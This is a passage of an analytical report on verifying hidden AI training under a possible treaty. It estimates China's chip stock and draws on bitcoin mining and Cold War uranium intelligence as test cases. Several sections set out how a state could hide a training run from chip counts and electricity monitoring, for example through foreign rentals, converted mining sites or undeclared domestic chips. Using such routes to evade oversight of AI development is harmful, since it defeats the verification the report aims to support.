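The training estimate starts from DeepSeek-V3, whose developer disclosed that training took 2.8 million chip-hours. ChinaTalk raises this by half to allow for under-reporting, then scales it up to cover the rest of China's developers, including five state or military-linked ones. The result is 298 million H100-equivalent hours a year. If training clusters are active for four months a year and busy 80% of that time, training needs 128,000 H100-equivalents. Both kinds of work together need about 558,000, which ChinaTalk treats as the fewest China could have.

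ChinaTalk gets from this floor to a total by assuming that only 20% of the chips China has bought are working at any moment. Dividing 558,000 by 20% gives 2.8 million, which is five times the floor and the same as the supply count. But the analyst had no direct measurement of the 20%, and his plausible range of 10% to 30% gives totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million.

The agreement between the two totals is therefore weak evidence, even though the analysts worked separately. The supply total includes a million rented chips, so the demand total is better compared with the 1.8 million chips in the country. The demand calculation also seems to count idle time twice, because the 558,000 already includes chips that are waiting for work. Spreading the training hours over a whole year gives 34,000 H100-equivalents, so about 271,000 are running at an average moment. If those are 20% of the total,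 China has about 1.4 million.

The chips that matter for a hidden project are those China has beyond the ones doing known work. Subtracting the floor from the 1.8 million chips in the country leaves about 1.3 million, or more if rented chips do some of the known work. In 100 days, these could perform about 4 × 10^27 FLOP at 16-bit precision, around forty times as much as a recent frontier run. This bound is very loose because many of the spare chips are probably poorly suited to training, which according to ChinaTalk requires China's best hardware, such as H800s and smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips.

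### Smuggled chips

Smuggling is the part of the supply most like a secret project, since smugglers also try to keep their chips out of the records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) adds up the cases in indictments and news investigations and gets almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Two cases account for nearly 90% of that total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found equipment holding only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI counts the 50,000 missing chips as possibly diverted.

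This tally could be too high because courts have not yet tested most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China. The Supermicro indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth of servers there. The tally could also be too low because it includes only publicly known cases. Epoch AI considers undercounting the larger problem and is almost certain that the true total exceeds 300,000.

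Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The interval is wide largely because the share of smuggling that is discovered is uncertain, and Epoch AI puts it anywhere between 10% and 80%. At 1.0 to 1.4 kW each, 660,000 H100-equivalents would draw 0.7 to 0.9 GW.

The top of that range is well above Koopmanschap and Barten's million. Smuggled Nvidia chips are first sold in the ordinary way, so a count based on revenue includes them but may assign them to the wrong owner or leave them in the "other" category. Epoch AI added smuggled chips to its ownership data only at the end of April 2026. Even after more tracing, more than a million chips may therefore remain unaccounted for.

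Much of the smuggling seems to supply ordinary commercial demand. One dealer told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order of 2,000. Reselling the chips is legal inside China. But Epoch AI estimates that 4% to 43% of smuggled chips bypass the dealers because the final users arrange the imports themselves. A secret state project would probably get its chips this way.

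Very small purchases can also matter under a strict agreement. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from public records, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. That is more than three times the number of chips in a 16-H100 cluster, the size at which monitoring would begin under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty.

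### What the official Chinese figure counts

In April 2026 China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced that the country had 1,882 exaflops (1 exaflops is 10^18 FLOP per second) of "intelligent computing" capacity at the end of March. CGTN (2026) specifies that the figure is for 16-bit numbers, which makes it equivalent to about 1.9 million H100s. CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026), from a Chinese state research institute, treats intelligent computing as a separate class from general computing and supercomputing. The ministry's figure therefore measures the capacity of AI hardware, whether or not anyone is using it.

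An earlier official figure is closer in date to ChinaTalk's count. Gao (2026), in *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二*, gives 1,590 exaflops at the end of 2025, about 12% below ChinaTalk's estimate for chips inside China. The figures agree well given how uncertain they are, but this may be partly luck. The announcements don't break the total down by chip or mention smuggled chips. Excluding smuggled chips lowers ChinaTalk's estimate to 1.4 million.

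Official bodies also disagree with each other. *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (TechNode, 2026) gives the ministry's figure for the end of June 2026 as 2,185 exaflops. The head of the National Institute of Data Development gave 2,400 exaflops for the same date (Internet Info Agency, 2026). The difference is about 215,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a very large hidden cluster.

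The growth rates are also odd. Zhou and Zhao (2026), in *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*, report 2,592 exaflops at the end of September 2026, up 146% in a year, which implies about 1,050 a year earlier. Reaching 1,590 by December 2025 would have taken over half a million H100-equivalents in three months, more than ChinaTalk's estimate of all the chips ever smuggled into China. It seems more likely that the agencies differ in what they include than that so many chips were delivered.

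Some press coverage made the ministry's figure sound like a discovery of secret computing. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) compares it with China's entries in the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. The Top500 measures speed on calculations with 64-bit numbers, which are more precise than 16-bit numbers but slower to process. For example, the processor in China's LineShine supercomputer is rated at 60.3 trillion FLOP per second at 64 bits and 241.2 trillion at 16 bits, according to Dongarra (2026). The difference is often larger for AI chips.

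The Star's article acknowledges that the figures aren't directly comparable and converts the Chinese total to 120–230 exaflops by the Top500 standard, which lowers the ratio from 6,000 to roughly 400–700. Much of the remaining gap is unsurprising. The ministry's total covers AI hardware across the whole country, while the Top500 lists individual supercomputers whose operators submit results, and China has stopped submitting its best ones. The ministry also announced this capacity at a press conference, so it isn't hidden in the sense that matters here.

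The figure can't serve as an upper bound on secret projects, since a government could leave its own out of the count. Official monitoring doesn't even cover all the hardware that is counted. CGTN reports that a national platform had connected about 72% of the capacity by the end of March, which leaves around half a million H100-equivalents outside it.

### Data centres with little to do

Many Chinese data centres have had power and equipment but too little work. Local governments in western China subsidised construction to attract investment, but The Strategist describes sites without enough fibre-optic cable, skilled workers or nearby customers. Some data centres use only 20–30% of their capacity, against a government goal of more than 60%. TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers* cites Chinese reports that up to 80% of the new computing capacity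 was idle. The Star's *Tech war* (2024) gives an often-quoted utilisation figure of under 5%, but this is less relevant because it concerns ordinary processors in privately held servers.

These figures measure how much of the equipment is in use, whereas utilisation in the training formula measures how fast a working chip runs. A low value of either reduces the compute a site delivers. If only a quarter of a site's chips are working, an estimate from its installed power will be four times too high. Readings of actual consumption would reduce this error, because idle chips draw less power.

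Data centres can sit idle during a chip shortage because much of the spare equipment is the wrong kind. Liang reports in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* that Chinese companies were short of advanced computing while lower-tier equipment sat underused. CAICT adds that moving a model between different makers' chips can require costly software rewrites, and that China's computing is scattered among many owners and regions. A secret project would therefore find it hard to combine much of the national total into one training run. TechNode counts 52 Chinese facilities with more than 10,000 AI chips each, which are much more suitable for a large run.

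Idle capacity lowers the best estimate of how much AI training China is doing, but not the upper bound. A government could take over an underused data centre that already has chips, cooling and a grid connection. No chips would be bought or sold, so the takeover wouldn't show up in a chip count, but the site's electricity use would rise.

### When both bounds fail

Using two bounds protects an analyst only if the same mistake doesn't invalidate both. When Chinese companies rent chips abroad, both national estimates can miss them, because the chips aren't in a count of hardware inside China and they draw electricity from another country's grid. ChinaTalk's estimate of what Chinese companies already rent is more than half as large as its estimate of the chips in China. The host country could find out who is using the chips, but only if it required cloud companies to identify their customers.

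Gaming chips could cause a similar problem. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer hardware out of their analysis, but they note that training methods that need little communication could eventually use it. Counts of AI hardware don't include gaming chips, and if a project spread them over many ordinary buildings, their power use would also be hard to notice.

Missing domestic production would be the most serious failure of a chip count for a country with its own chip industry. ChinaTalk leaves out Tsingmicro and Sunrise, each of which has shipped at least 10,000 chips, because it could find neither specifications nor order numbers. Epoch AI's ownership data cover only one Chinese maker, Huawei. The smaller makers in ChinaTalk's count add about 200,000 H100-equivalents, which would need 0.4 GW before cooling if their chips are as inefficient as Huawei's.

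Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips, because it would be too large and complex. Undeclared production at a known factory is easier to imagine. If a hidden project used such chips and generated its own electricity, neither a chip count nor grid records would reveal it. The analyst also wouldn't know how efficient the chips were. If they performed more FLOP per joule than Nvidia's Rubin, even a correct power figure would give too low a bound on the project's computation.

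Huawei's chips currently need about two and a half times as much power as those in Colossus 2 for the same computing capacity. A developer who avoids the chip count by using Chinese chips therefore has to conceal a larger power supply and more cooling equipment.

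## Unreported cryptocurrency mining as a test case

Bitcoin mining is the closest thing to a past trial of these methods. It is computing on an industrial scale, some operators hide it, and several groups have tried to estimate how much power it uses. Anyone can also work out how much computing the world's miners do in total, including the hidden ones, which isn't possible for AI training.

Bitcoin is a digital currency whose users keep a shared public record of payments. Miners add payments to the record in batches called blocks. Their machines make enormous numbers of random guesses at the answer to a puzzle, and the first miner to find an answer publishes the block and collects new bitcoins. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026), the puzzle's difficulty adjusts so that a new block typically appears every ten minutes.

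The mining difficulty is public, and it determines how many guesses a block takes on average. Dividing that number by the average time between blocks gives the hashrate, the number of guesses per second across the whole network. Philpot (2026), in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, puts it at about 940 exahashes per second (EH/s) in mid-2026, or 9.4 × 10^20 guesses per second. Luck makes one day's figure uncertain by about 8% and a month's average by about 1.5%. The hashrate includes secret miners because they have to publish blocks to get paid, whereas a developer training a model in secret publishes nothing.

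### From guesses to gigawatts

The Cambridge Bitcoin Electricity Consumption Index, which University of Cambridge researchers launched in 2019, converts the hashrate into electricity. This is the AI calculation in reverse, since here the computing is known and the power isn't. The index works in four steps:

1. Take the day's hashrate.
2. List the mining machines that would earn more than their electricity costs, at an assumed 5 US cents per kilowatt-hour.
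3. Assume how much of the computing each model does, and work out the average energy per guess.
4. Multiply the hashrate by that average and add an overhead for cooling.

The energy figure is in joules per terahash (J/TH), a terahash being 10^12 guesses. At 30 J/TH, every exahash per second needs 30 MW.

Hashrate alone is a poor guide to power use. The Congressional Research Service quotes a comparison in which 14 terahashes per second could come from one mining machine drawing 1.4 kW or from half a million PlayStation 3 consoles drawing 40 MW. Nobody would mine on the consoles, because the electricity would cost far more than the bitcoins were worth. The index excludes such unprofitable hardware, but its range is still wide. The lower bound assumes efficient machines and an overhead factor of 1.01, while the upper bound assumes inefficient but profitable machines and a factor of 1.20.

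The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) collects the American government's energy statistics. Its *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024) lists the index's estimates for the end of January 2024 as a lower bound of 9.1 GW, a best guess of 19.0 GW and an upper bound of 44.0 GW. The upper bound is almost five times the lower, even though the amount of computing is known quite accurately. An analyst studying a secret state AI project couldn't even rule out unprofitable hardware, because a state doesn't need the project to make money.

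### The 2023 revision

In August 2023 Cambridge cut its estimate of Bitcoin's electricity use in 2021 from 104.0 to 89.0 TWh. Neumueller (2023), in *Bitcoin electricity consumption*, traces the error to the third step. The index had assumed that every profitable model less than five years old did an equal share of the computing. When mining became very lucrative in 2021, old machines were profitable again, so the index counted them as doing as much of the computing as new ones. Its estimate of miners' average energy use rose from about 50 J/TH in October 2020 to almost 80 in February 2021, which implied that the world's miners had become 60% less efficient in four months. Under the same assumption, the index for December 2017 had consisted mostly of machines released in 2013 and 2014.

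The revision lowered the average for 2021 from 74.2 to 63.6 J/TH. The old average and the old electricity estimate are each 17% higher than their revised values, so the assumed efficiency accounts for essentially the whole error.

Neumueller checked the assumed mix of machines against sales by Canaan, one of the three big manufacturers. Machines less than a year old made up 44.8% of the computing capacity that Canaan sold from 2017 to 2021. Their share of the network's computing capacity at the end of 2021 was 12.1% in the old index and 20.9% in the revised one. He also converted the weight of mining equipment imported into the United States over a year into computing capacity and scaled it up to the world. The result was 147 EH/s of new capacity, compared with an actual rise of 131 EH/s, which supports the idea that new machines drove the growth.

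Neither check measured electricity use, so 89 TWh is still an estimate, though a better one. Canaan sells less than a fifth of the world's machines, but its sales suggest that even the revised index may include too many old ones. The *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report*, a later survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, also suggests that the index may be too high. It put consumption at 138 TWh a year in mid-2024, or 15.8 GW, compared with the index's 19.0 GW five months earlier. Some of the difference may be a real fall in consumption, because the reward for each block halved in April 2024 and made old machines less profitable.

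An analyst who starts from electricity and makes the same mistake would underestimate computing. If the analyst knew that miners had used 89 TWh but assumed an efficiency of 74.2 J/TH, the estimate would have been 14% too low. A wrong assumption about efficiency also distorted American estimates of Soviet enriched uranium.

### China after the ban

China had 46% of the world's hashrate in April 2021, according to K33's *China failed to ban bitcoin mining* (2022). The government banned mining that June, and Cambridge's data showed China's share at zero in July and August, then at 22% in September.

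The data came from four mining pools, groups of miners who combine their computing and share the rewards. The pools told the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance where their members' connections seemed to come from. The Centre's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) acknowledges that miners can disguise their location by routing their connections through another country. The same data regularly put 3% of the world's mining in Germany and 2% in Ireland, though the Centre knows of no significant mining in either country.

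Cambridge doubts that miners could have found or built so many hidden sites in a month. It thinks many of them never stopped mining, but hid behind foreign connections until they felt confident enough to use Chinese ones, which are faster and so lose them fewer rewards. The public hashrate supports this explanation. Cambridge's country figures imply that the whole network grew by about 16 EH/s between August and September, while the hashrate reported for China grew by 30 EH/s. Unless miners elsewhere switched off about 14 EH/s that month, nearly half of China's apparently new capacity was already running in August but attributed to other countries.

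The pool data are therefore least reliable just after a ban, when miners have the most reason to mislead. From the day it took effect, an AI treaty would give developers a similar reason to hide training runs.

Later estimates rely less on connection data. Hashrate Index, a data service run by the mining company Luxor, also uses machine sales and the spread of mining software, according to its *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026). The service's figure for late 2025 comes from its *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025).

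| Date | China's share | Hashrate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–August 2021 | 0% | 0 | Cambridge |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | 30 EH/s | Cambridge |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | about 40 EH/s | Cambridge |
| Late 2025 | 14.1% | 145 EH/s | Hashrate Index |
| January 2026 | 11.7% | 125 EH/s | Hashrate Index |
| Mid-2026 | 12.2% | 115 EH/s | Philpot |

China's share has fallen since 2022, but its hashrate has roughly tripled because the whole network grew. LexisNexis' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* attributes the recovery to cheap electricity and a boom in data centre construction. Canaan's accounts provide separate evidence of the recovery, with China's share of the company's revenue rising from 2.8% in 2022 to 30.3% in 2024, according to Spirkovski's *China's Underground Bitcoin Mining Rebounds to 14% of Global Hashrate Despite Ban*.

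Surveys miss most of this activity because illegal miners have little reason to respond. In Cambridge's mid-2024 survey of 49 mining firms, the United States had 75.4% of the reported mining and China wasn't among the top five countries.

The electricity used by China's banned mining can be estimated from the world average energy per hash. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix* gives a preliminary Cambridge figure of 190 TWh a year for Bitcoin mining worldwide in December 2025, which works out at about 20 J/TH. At that efficiency, 115 EH/s needs 2.3 GW. If underground miners only match the mid-2024 world average of 28.2 J/TH, they need 3.2 GW.

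Five years after the ban, China still seems to have 2 to 3 GW of prohibited computing. That is 0.2–0.3% of its electricity consumption, too little to show up when an analyst subtracts known uses from a national total. The Chinese government may still be able to find the miners by other means. Hashrate Index describes some of them as "semi-tolerated", and officials may not be looking very hard.

### Miners caught through their electricity

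Malaysia has looked harder for unreported mining because its miners steal power. The Star's *Tenaga Nasional incurs losses of RM4.6bil from crypto power theft* (2025) reports that the national utility found 13,827 premises mining with illegal electricity between 2020 and August 2025, at a cost of US$1.11 billion. The Star's *Power theft from crypto mining cost TNB RM5.14bil since 2020* (2025) gives a slightly later count of 14,489 premises, though that theft was mostly, not wholly, linked to mining. Eng's *RM4.57 bil in power stolen for crypto mining since 2020, Parliament told* reports that the utility now keeps a database of suspected premises and their owners or tenants.

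Some of these operations are tiny. Malaysiakini's *How crypto miners are stealing power in Southeast Asia* (2026) describes a July 2026 raid on four rented premises in the state of Johor, where 71 machines had been running for about a month. At 1.4 to 3.3 kW per machine, the premises drew an average of only 25 to 60 kW each. Koopmanschap and Barten think meter readings can't single out a facility, even one that draws 100 kW.

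Theft probably explains the difference. A utility can compare the electricity it sends to a neighbourhood with the amount it bills there, and a miner who bypasses the meter creates a gap between the two. This applies the subtraction method to a few streets instead of a country, with good measurements of both totals. A miner who paid the bill would create no gap and would look like any other business. A secret AI project could also pay its bill, and a state project might control the utility.

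We also can't tell from the Malaysian figures what share of illegal miners the authorities catch. The Star's *Over 75,000 crypto mining machines seized, 629 arrested since 2022* (2026) reports the seizure of enough machines to draw 100 to 250 MW. Philpot estimates that Malaysia still mines at about 6 EH/s, which requires roughly 120 to 170 MW, though some of that mining may be legal.

Power plant records have also shown the effects of mining in the United States, where it was legal. Nearly every American plant reports its generation to the EIA. At five small plants in Montana, New York and Pennsylvania, output rose sharply from 2021, when miners moved in, and the plants used a growing share of it on site. The EIA knew which plants to examine from press articles and company reports, so the records only confirmed mining that was already known. Finding an unknown site among thousands of plants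 would be harder.

### The American list of mining sites

The EIA's wider attempt to measure American mining shows that this is hard even when most operators aren't hiding. The EIA identified 137 sites from trade publications, company accounts, news articles, internet searches and miners' replies to letters from members of Congress. It found the maximum power of 101 of them, totaling 10,275 MW, or 2.3% of average American electricity demand.

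That total leaves out 36 sites, but it also counts the most each site might draw, not what it used. Assuming that the mines run at 80% of capacity, the EIA estimated that they use about 70 TWh a year. It made a second estimate of 25 to 91 TWh from the Cambridge index by giving the United States 38% of world consumption, its share in January 2022. The first estimate falls inside this range, but the range is so wide that this is a weak test. Applying the same 38% to Cambridge's best guess for 2023 gives about 46 TWh, so the estimate from the list of sites is about 50% higher.

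The EIA planned to measure miners' electricity use with a compulsory monthly survey. Mining companies sued, and the EIA withdrew the survey on 1 March 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service, by April 2026 the agency had not tried again to survey miners, but it had begun three voluntary pilot studies of data centres and planned to make a later survey compulsory.

### What miners can do that AI developers can't

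Each guess in bitcoin mining is independent of the others, so a machine in a rented house is as useful as one in a large hall. The machine needs only a modest internet connection, and the rest of the network keeps running if it stops for an hour. A 10 MW mine could be divided among 170 to 400 buildings like those in Johor without losing any output.

An AI project divided in the same way would have about 20 to 60 H100s in each building. The chips in a training run have to exchange model updates. Developers can train across several sites, but nobody has shown that a frontier run would work across hundreds of tiny ones. AI servers also need better cooling and more reliable power than mining machines do. A large training run would therefore be harder to hide in ordinary buildings than small illegal mines have been.

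However, mining sites could hide AI training. The 101 American mines with known capacity average about 100 MW, and many owners are interested in switching to AI. Philpot reports that publicly listed mining companies have announced over $70 billion of contracts for AI and similar computing, though only about 10% of miners in Cambridge's latest survey had allocated power to it.

If an owner secretly replaced mining machines with AI chips, the site's maximum power draw might not change. New cooling equipment and fibre-optic cables could reveal the switch, and so could the pattern of electricity use. Many miners shut down when power is expensive, but an AI developer would be reluctant to interrupt a training run, so a mine that began running through periods of high prices would deserve a closer look.

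## American estimates of Soviet enriched uranium

American analysts studying the Soviet atomic programme estimated how much power the secret plants drew, then calculated how much enriched uranium that power could produce. Anyone estimating hidden AI training also has to work from electricity to output, whereas with bitcoin, outsiders know how much computing the miners do and have to estimate the electricity. Russian plant histories published since the Cold War make it possible to check both of the analysts' steps. They estimated the power very well but had trouble throughout with calculating the uranium output.

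### Why enrichment takes so much electricity

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. The uranium in Soviet weapons was about 90% uranium-235. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by weight, which differs by little more than 1%.

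The plant splits the uranium it takes in (the feed) into an enriched product and a depleted remainder (the tails). The separative work unit, or SWU, measures how much sorting this involves:

*SWU = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f)*

P, T and F are the kilograms of product, tails and feed, and p, t and f are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. V(x) is (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x)), which is zero for an even mixture and rises as the mixture gets purer in either isotope. The formula therefore counts the work of depleting the tails as well as enriching the product.

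In an example from the WISE Uranium Project, enriching about 8 tonnes of natural uranium produces one tonne of power-station fuel at 3.6% uranium-235 and 7 tonnes of tails at 0.3%. This takes 4,531 SWU, or about 4.5 per kilogram of fuel.

Weapons-grade uranium takes far more separative work per kilogram than reactor fuel. Podvig (2011), in *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia*, reconstructs Soviet output plant by plant, and his totals work out to about 211 SWU per kilogram of 90% uranium. He assumes that the tails averaged 0.265% uranium-235 and that the feed was slightly poorer than natural uranium because it had already been through the plutonium reactors. With tails of 0.3%, a kilogram would take only about 200 SWU. Outsiders couldn't observe how much uranium-235 was left in the tails, so even if they had known the total SWU exactly, their estimates of the enriched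 uranium produced would have been uncertain by several percent.

Both superpowers began with gaseous diffusion, which the Norwegian defence research institute FFI (2008) describes as the first generation of enrichment technology. Compressors push uranium hexafluoride gas against a barrier with microscopic pores. Molecules containing uranium-235 are slightly lighter, so they move slightly faster and get through more often. Each pass raises the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by at most 0.43%, so the plant has to repeat the process thousands of times, recompressing the gas before each barrier, and the compressors run day and night.

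Mature American diffusion plants used roughly 2,400 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per SWU. At that rate, a kilogram of weapon-grade uranium takes about half a million kWh, or what 50 American homes use in a year. A plant of this kind cannot hide its power consumption, and as long as its machines stay the same, its uranium output is proportional to the power it uses.

### A photograph of a control room

Lowenhaupt's *The Decryption of a Picture* describes how the CIA measured that power. He worked in the agency's Nuclear Energy Division with Charles Reeves, an engineer who had controlled the flow of electricity around Boston for a utility. Reeves traced generating stations and transmission lines to work out how much power reached the Soviet atomic sites. A separate group of economic analysts applied the subtraction method to the regions around those sites. Managers doubted that either method would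 ever give reliable figures.

The most important region was the Urals, where the CIA knew of three atomic sites. One was a plutonium complex at Kyshtym in the south, and another was a diffusion plant north of Sverdlovsk at a place the CIA called Verkh-Neyvinsk, now Novouralsk. The third, farther north near Nizhnyaya Tura, was a closed complex whose purpose nobody in the agency knew. The Soviet government treated the region's power system as secret, and the only serious accounts the Americans had of the whole network were two reports written for the German general staff in 1944.

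In August 1958 Reeves showed Lowenhaupt a picture from the July issue of *Ogonëk*, a popular Soviet magazine. It showed the control room in Sverdlovsk that directed the Urals grid. A diagram on the wall behind the operators showed power stations, substations and the lines between them. Censors had taped over the names and meters, and the magazine had cut off the edges. Reeves had never seen a Soviet control room and didn't know what the symbols meant, or even which way was north.

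He started with an unusual power station, the Kama hydroelectric station near Perm. A long panel in the corner of the picture had its lines connected in the same pattern as a diagram of Kama he remembered from a Soviet trade journal. Soviet publications had reported two 220-kilovolt lines from Kama to a substation serving Sverdlovsk, so the panel at the other end of the lines had to be that substation. Another line led from there to a panel with eight dots. If the dots were generators, this was the South Urals power station, where a British delegation had counted eight generators the year before. A second station had five dots, which also matched the delegation's count.

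Reeves took about five months to fill in the rest. He later said he had used 103 references from Soviet newspapers and technical journals, four reports from visiting delegations, 11 from returned prisoners of war and perhaps 25 local photographs. A book celebrating 40 years of electricity in the Urals listed an important line from Nizhnyaya Tura "to Sverdlovsk" as 102 miles long. Reeves measured 102 miles along the railway and reached Novouralsk, well short of Sverdlovsk.

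Reeves also used photographs from unmanned balloons that had drifted across the Soviet Union. He could estimate how many power lines ran along a route from the width of the cut through the forest. One balloon, recovered from the water off Iceland, had photographed the line from Nizhnyaya Tura bypassing the industrial city of Nizhniy Tagil. This showed that the big power station at Nizhnyaya Tura existed only to supply the two northern atomic sites. A copy of the *Ogonëk* picture cropped slightly less at the top then revealed another substation at Novouralsk.

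In April 1959 Reeves estimated the power supply to the Novouralsk diffusion plant at 1,000 MW, plus or minus 15%, about half of what the American plant at Oak Ridge used. He also estimated that the plutonium reactor at Kyshtym used 150 MW, plus or minus 30%, and that the complex near Nizhnyaya Tura used up to 100 MW.

Three months later a U-2 spy plane photographed both northern sites. Its pictures of the substations and power lines confirmed most of what Reeves had deduced, and analysts concluded that his figure for Novouralsk was only about 10% too high. This puts the plant's consumption at roughly 900 MW, well within his margin of error. Both figures were American estimates, since nobody in Washington had seen the plant's meters, but estimates based on aerial photographs and on a magazine picture are unlikely to share many errors. Clouds covered Kyshtym, so the figure for the reactor went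 unchecked.

Reeves had advantages that an analyst looking for a secret data centre might not have. He already knew where the plants were, and each was so large that the state had built power stations and lines specially for it. The power figures still didn't show what a site was for. It took U-2 flights to establish that the Soviet Union made and stored nuclear weapons at Nizhnyaya Tura.

### The efficiency nobody could see

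Before Reeves's work, the analysts had hardly any basis for estimating Soviet enrichment. The CIA's *The Soviet Atomic Energy Program to Mid-1957* (1954) lists the lack of evidence on separation capacity among the most serious gaps in their knowledge of the programme. Several quite different Soviet plans fitted what little they knew, so they took an average to calculate the weapons stockpile.

By 1965 American analysts had fairly accurate figures for the diffusion plants' power consumption, based on aerial and satellite pictures and studies of the grid. Bukharin, in *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, reports that they still considered their estimates of the plants' efficiency, and therefore of their output, very uncertain. Efficiency depended on the barriers, the compressors and how operators ran the plants, and the CIA had no reliable source inside the buildings.

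Lowenhaupt's figure of 900 MW amounts to 7.9 billion kWh over a year. At the American rate of 2,400 kWh per SWU, that much electricity would produce 3.3 million SWU. Podvig puts the capacity of the Novouralsk plants at 0.9 million SWU a year at the end of 1957, so an analyst who assumed American efficiency would have overestimated the site's capacity by a factor of 3.7.

At 211 SWU per kilogram and Podvig's figure of 20 kg per warhead, the American rate implies enough uranium for about 780 warheads a year, compared with about 210 at the capacity Podvig gives.

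The magazine picture dates from between mid-1957 and July 1958, but the U-2 flew in July 1959, after the operators had begun an upgrade that doubled the site's capacity to about 1.8 million SWU a year in 1962. If capacity rose steadily, it was about 1.2 million SWU a year when the U-2 passed over, so the American rate was still 2.7 times too high. The table gives the energy use that each comparison implies and what 900 MW would produce at that rate.

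| Technology and date | kWh per SWU | Output of 900 MW, million SWU a year |
|---|---|---|
| Mature American diffusion | 2,400 | 3.3 |
| Novouralsk, capacity at end of 1957 | 8,800 | 0.9 |
| Novouralsk, interpolated to mid-1959 | 6,600 | 1.2 |
| Novouralsk in 1962, if it still drew 900 MW | 4,400 | 1.8 |
| Soviet centrifuges, derived below | 80–120 | 66–99 |

These Soviet figures are only approximate. Some of the power must have gone to the town and to machines that were not yet working properly. Podvig's estimate of capacity in 1957 also relies partly on a Russian account that output had grown to 100 times that of the first plant in 1950, a figure that seems rounded. He had better evidence for the largest plant on the site, because Russian sources give the productivity of individual diffusion machines. Even if his total were half the true capacity, an estimate that assumed American efficiency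 would still have been nearly twice the true figure.

Reeves's power estimate was off by about 10%, while the choice of conversion factor could change the result severalfold. American plants were a poor guide to that factor because Soviet engineers had started later, with worse machines, and were still improving them quickly.

### The 1961 estimate against the plants' history

Reeves and the economic analysts spent about another year on a full history of the power supply to the Urals atomic sites from 1947 to 1957. The CIA's *The Soviet Atomic Energy Program* (1961) probably drew on that work. According to NonPro Archive's *The Soviet Nuclear Program*, a summary from an online document collection, American analysts believed the Soviet Union had produced the equivalent of 76,000 kg of weapon-grade uranium by mid-1961. They expected the total to reach about 285,000 kg by mid-1966.

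American analysts had identified the right plants. They listed two diffusion plants and a probable third near Lake Baikal, and thought no other large ones were operating. Podvig's history lists three operating at the time, in Novouralsk, in Seversk near Tomsk, and in Angarsk, which is in the Baikal region. The fourth, at Zelenogorsk, didn't start until October 1962.

Podvig doesn't publish a total for 1961, but his dates and capacities are enough to calculate one. The table assumes that capacity rose in a straight line between the dates he gives and that each plant reached full capacity in the middle of the year he names.

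| Plant | Capacity, million SWU a year | Total to mid-1961, million SWU |
|---|---|---|
| Novouralsk | 0.01 in 1950, 0.9 at end of 1957, 1.8 in 1962 | 6.2 |
| Seversk | Started July 1953, 1.3 in 1961 | 5.2 |
| Angarsk | Started October 1957, 1.3 in 1963 | 1.6 |
| All three | | 13.0 |

At 211 SWU per kilogram, 13.0 million SWU makes about 62,000 kg of weapon-grade uranium. By this calculation, the 1961 estimate was about 23% too high. If the tails were 0.3%, which Podvig considers typical of diffusion plants, it was about 17% too high.

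The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that new machines were added at a steady rate within each period. If most of them arrived late in each period, the total falls to about 46,000 kg. If most arrived early, it rises to about 79,000 kg, slightly above the American figure. The analysts probably overestimated Soviet production, but not by much, and they may have been almost exactly right.

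This is a surprisingly good result for analysts who said they couldn't judge the plants' efficiency. The NonPro Archive summary gives no margin of error or figure for energy per SWU, but the total suggests that the analysts didn't simply apply the American rate of 2,400 kWh per SWU. At that rate, the 900 MW at Novouralsk would have produced 11.5 million SWU between the start of 1958 and mid-1961. The whole 76,000 kg needed only about 16 million, which would leave less than 5 million for Novouralsk's earlier output, eight years of work at Seversk and nearly four at Angarsk. The analysts presumably assumed much less efficient machines, though errors in the power figures for the other plants could also have lowered the total.

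The forecast for 1966 was much less accurate. Extending the same calculation by five years, with Zelenogorsk and the first large centrifuge plants included, gives about 180,000 kg, so the American figure was nearly 60% too high. The analysts had expected the Soviet Union to produce 209,000 kg in those five years, while Podvig's capacities allow about 119,000 kg. The error came partly from misjudging Soviet plans rather than from converting power use into uranium output. Analysts could use power consumption to estimate the output of existing plants, but the forecast also depended on plants the Soviet government had yet to build.

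### The switch to centrifuges

Soviet engineers were meanwhile developing a second way to enrich uranium. A gas centrifuge is a tall, thin cylinder that spins uranium hexafluoride very fast, which pushes the heavier molecules towards the wall and leaves the gas near the middle slightly richer in uranium-235. Each machine enriches very little uranium, so a plant needs hundreds of thousands of them. But the rotors turn in a near-vacuum on bearings with hardly any friction, so they need little power to keep spinning.

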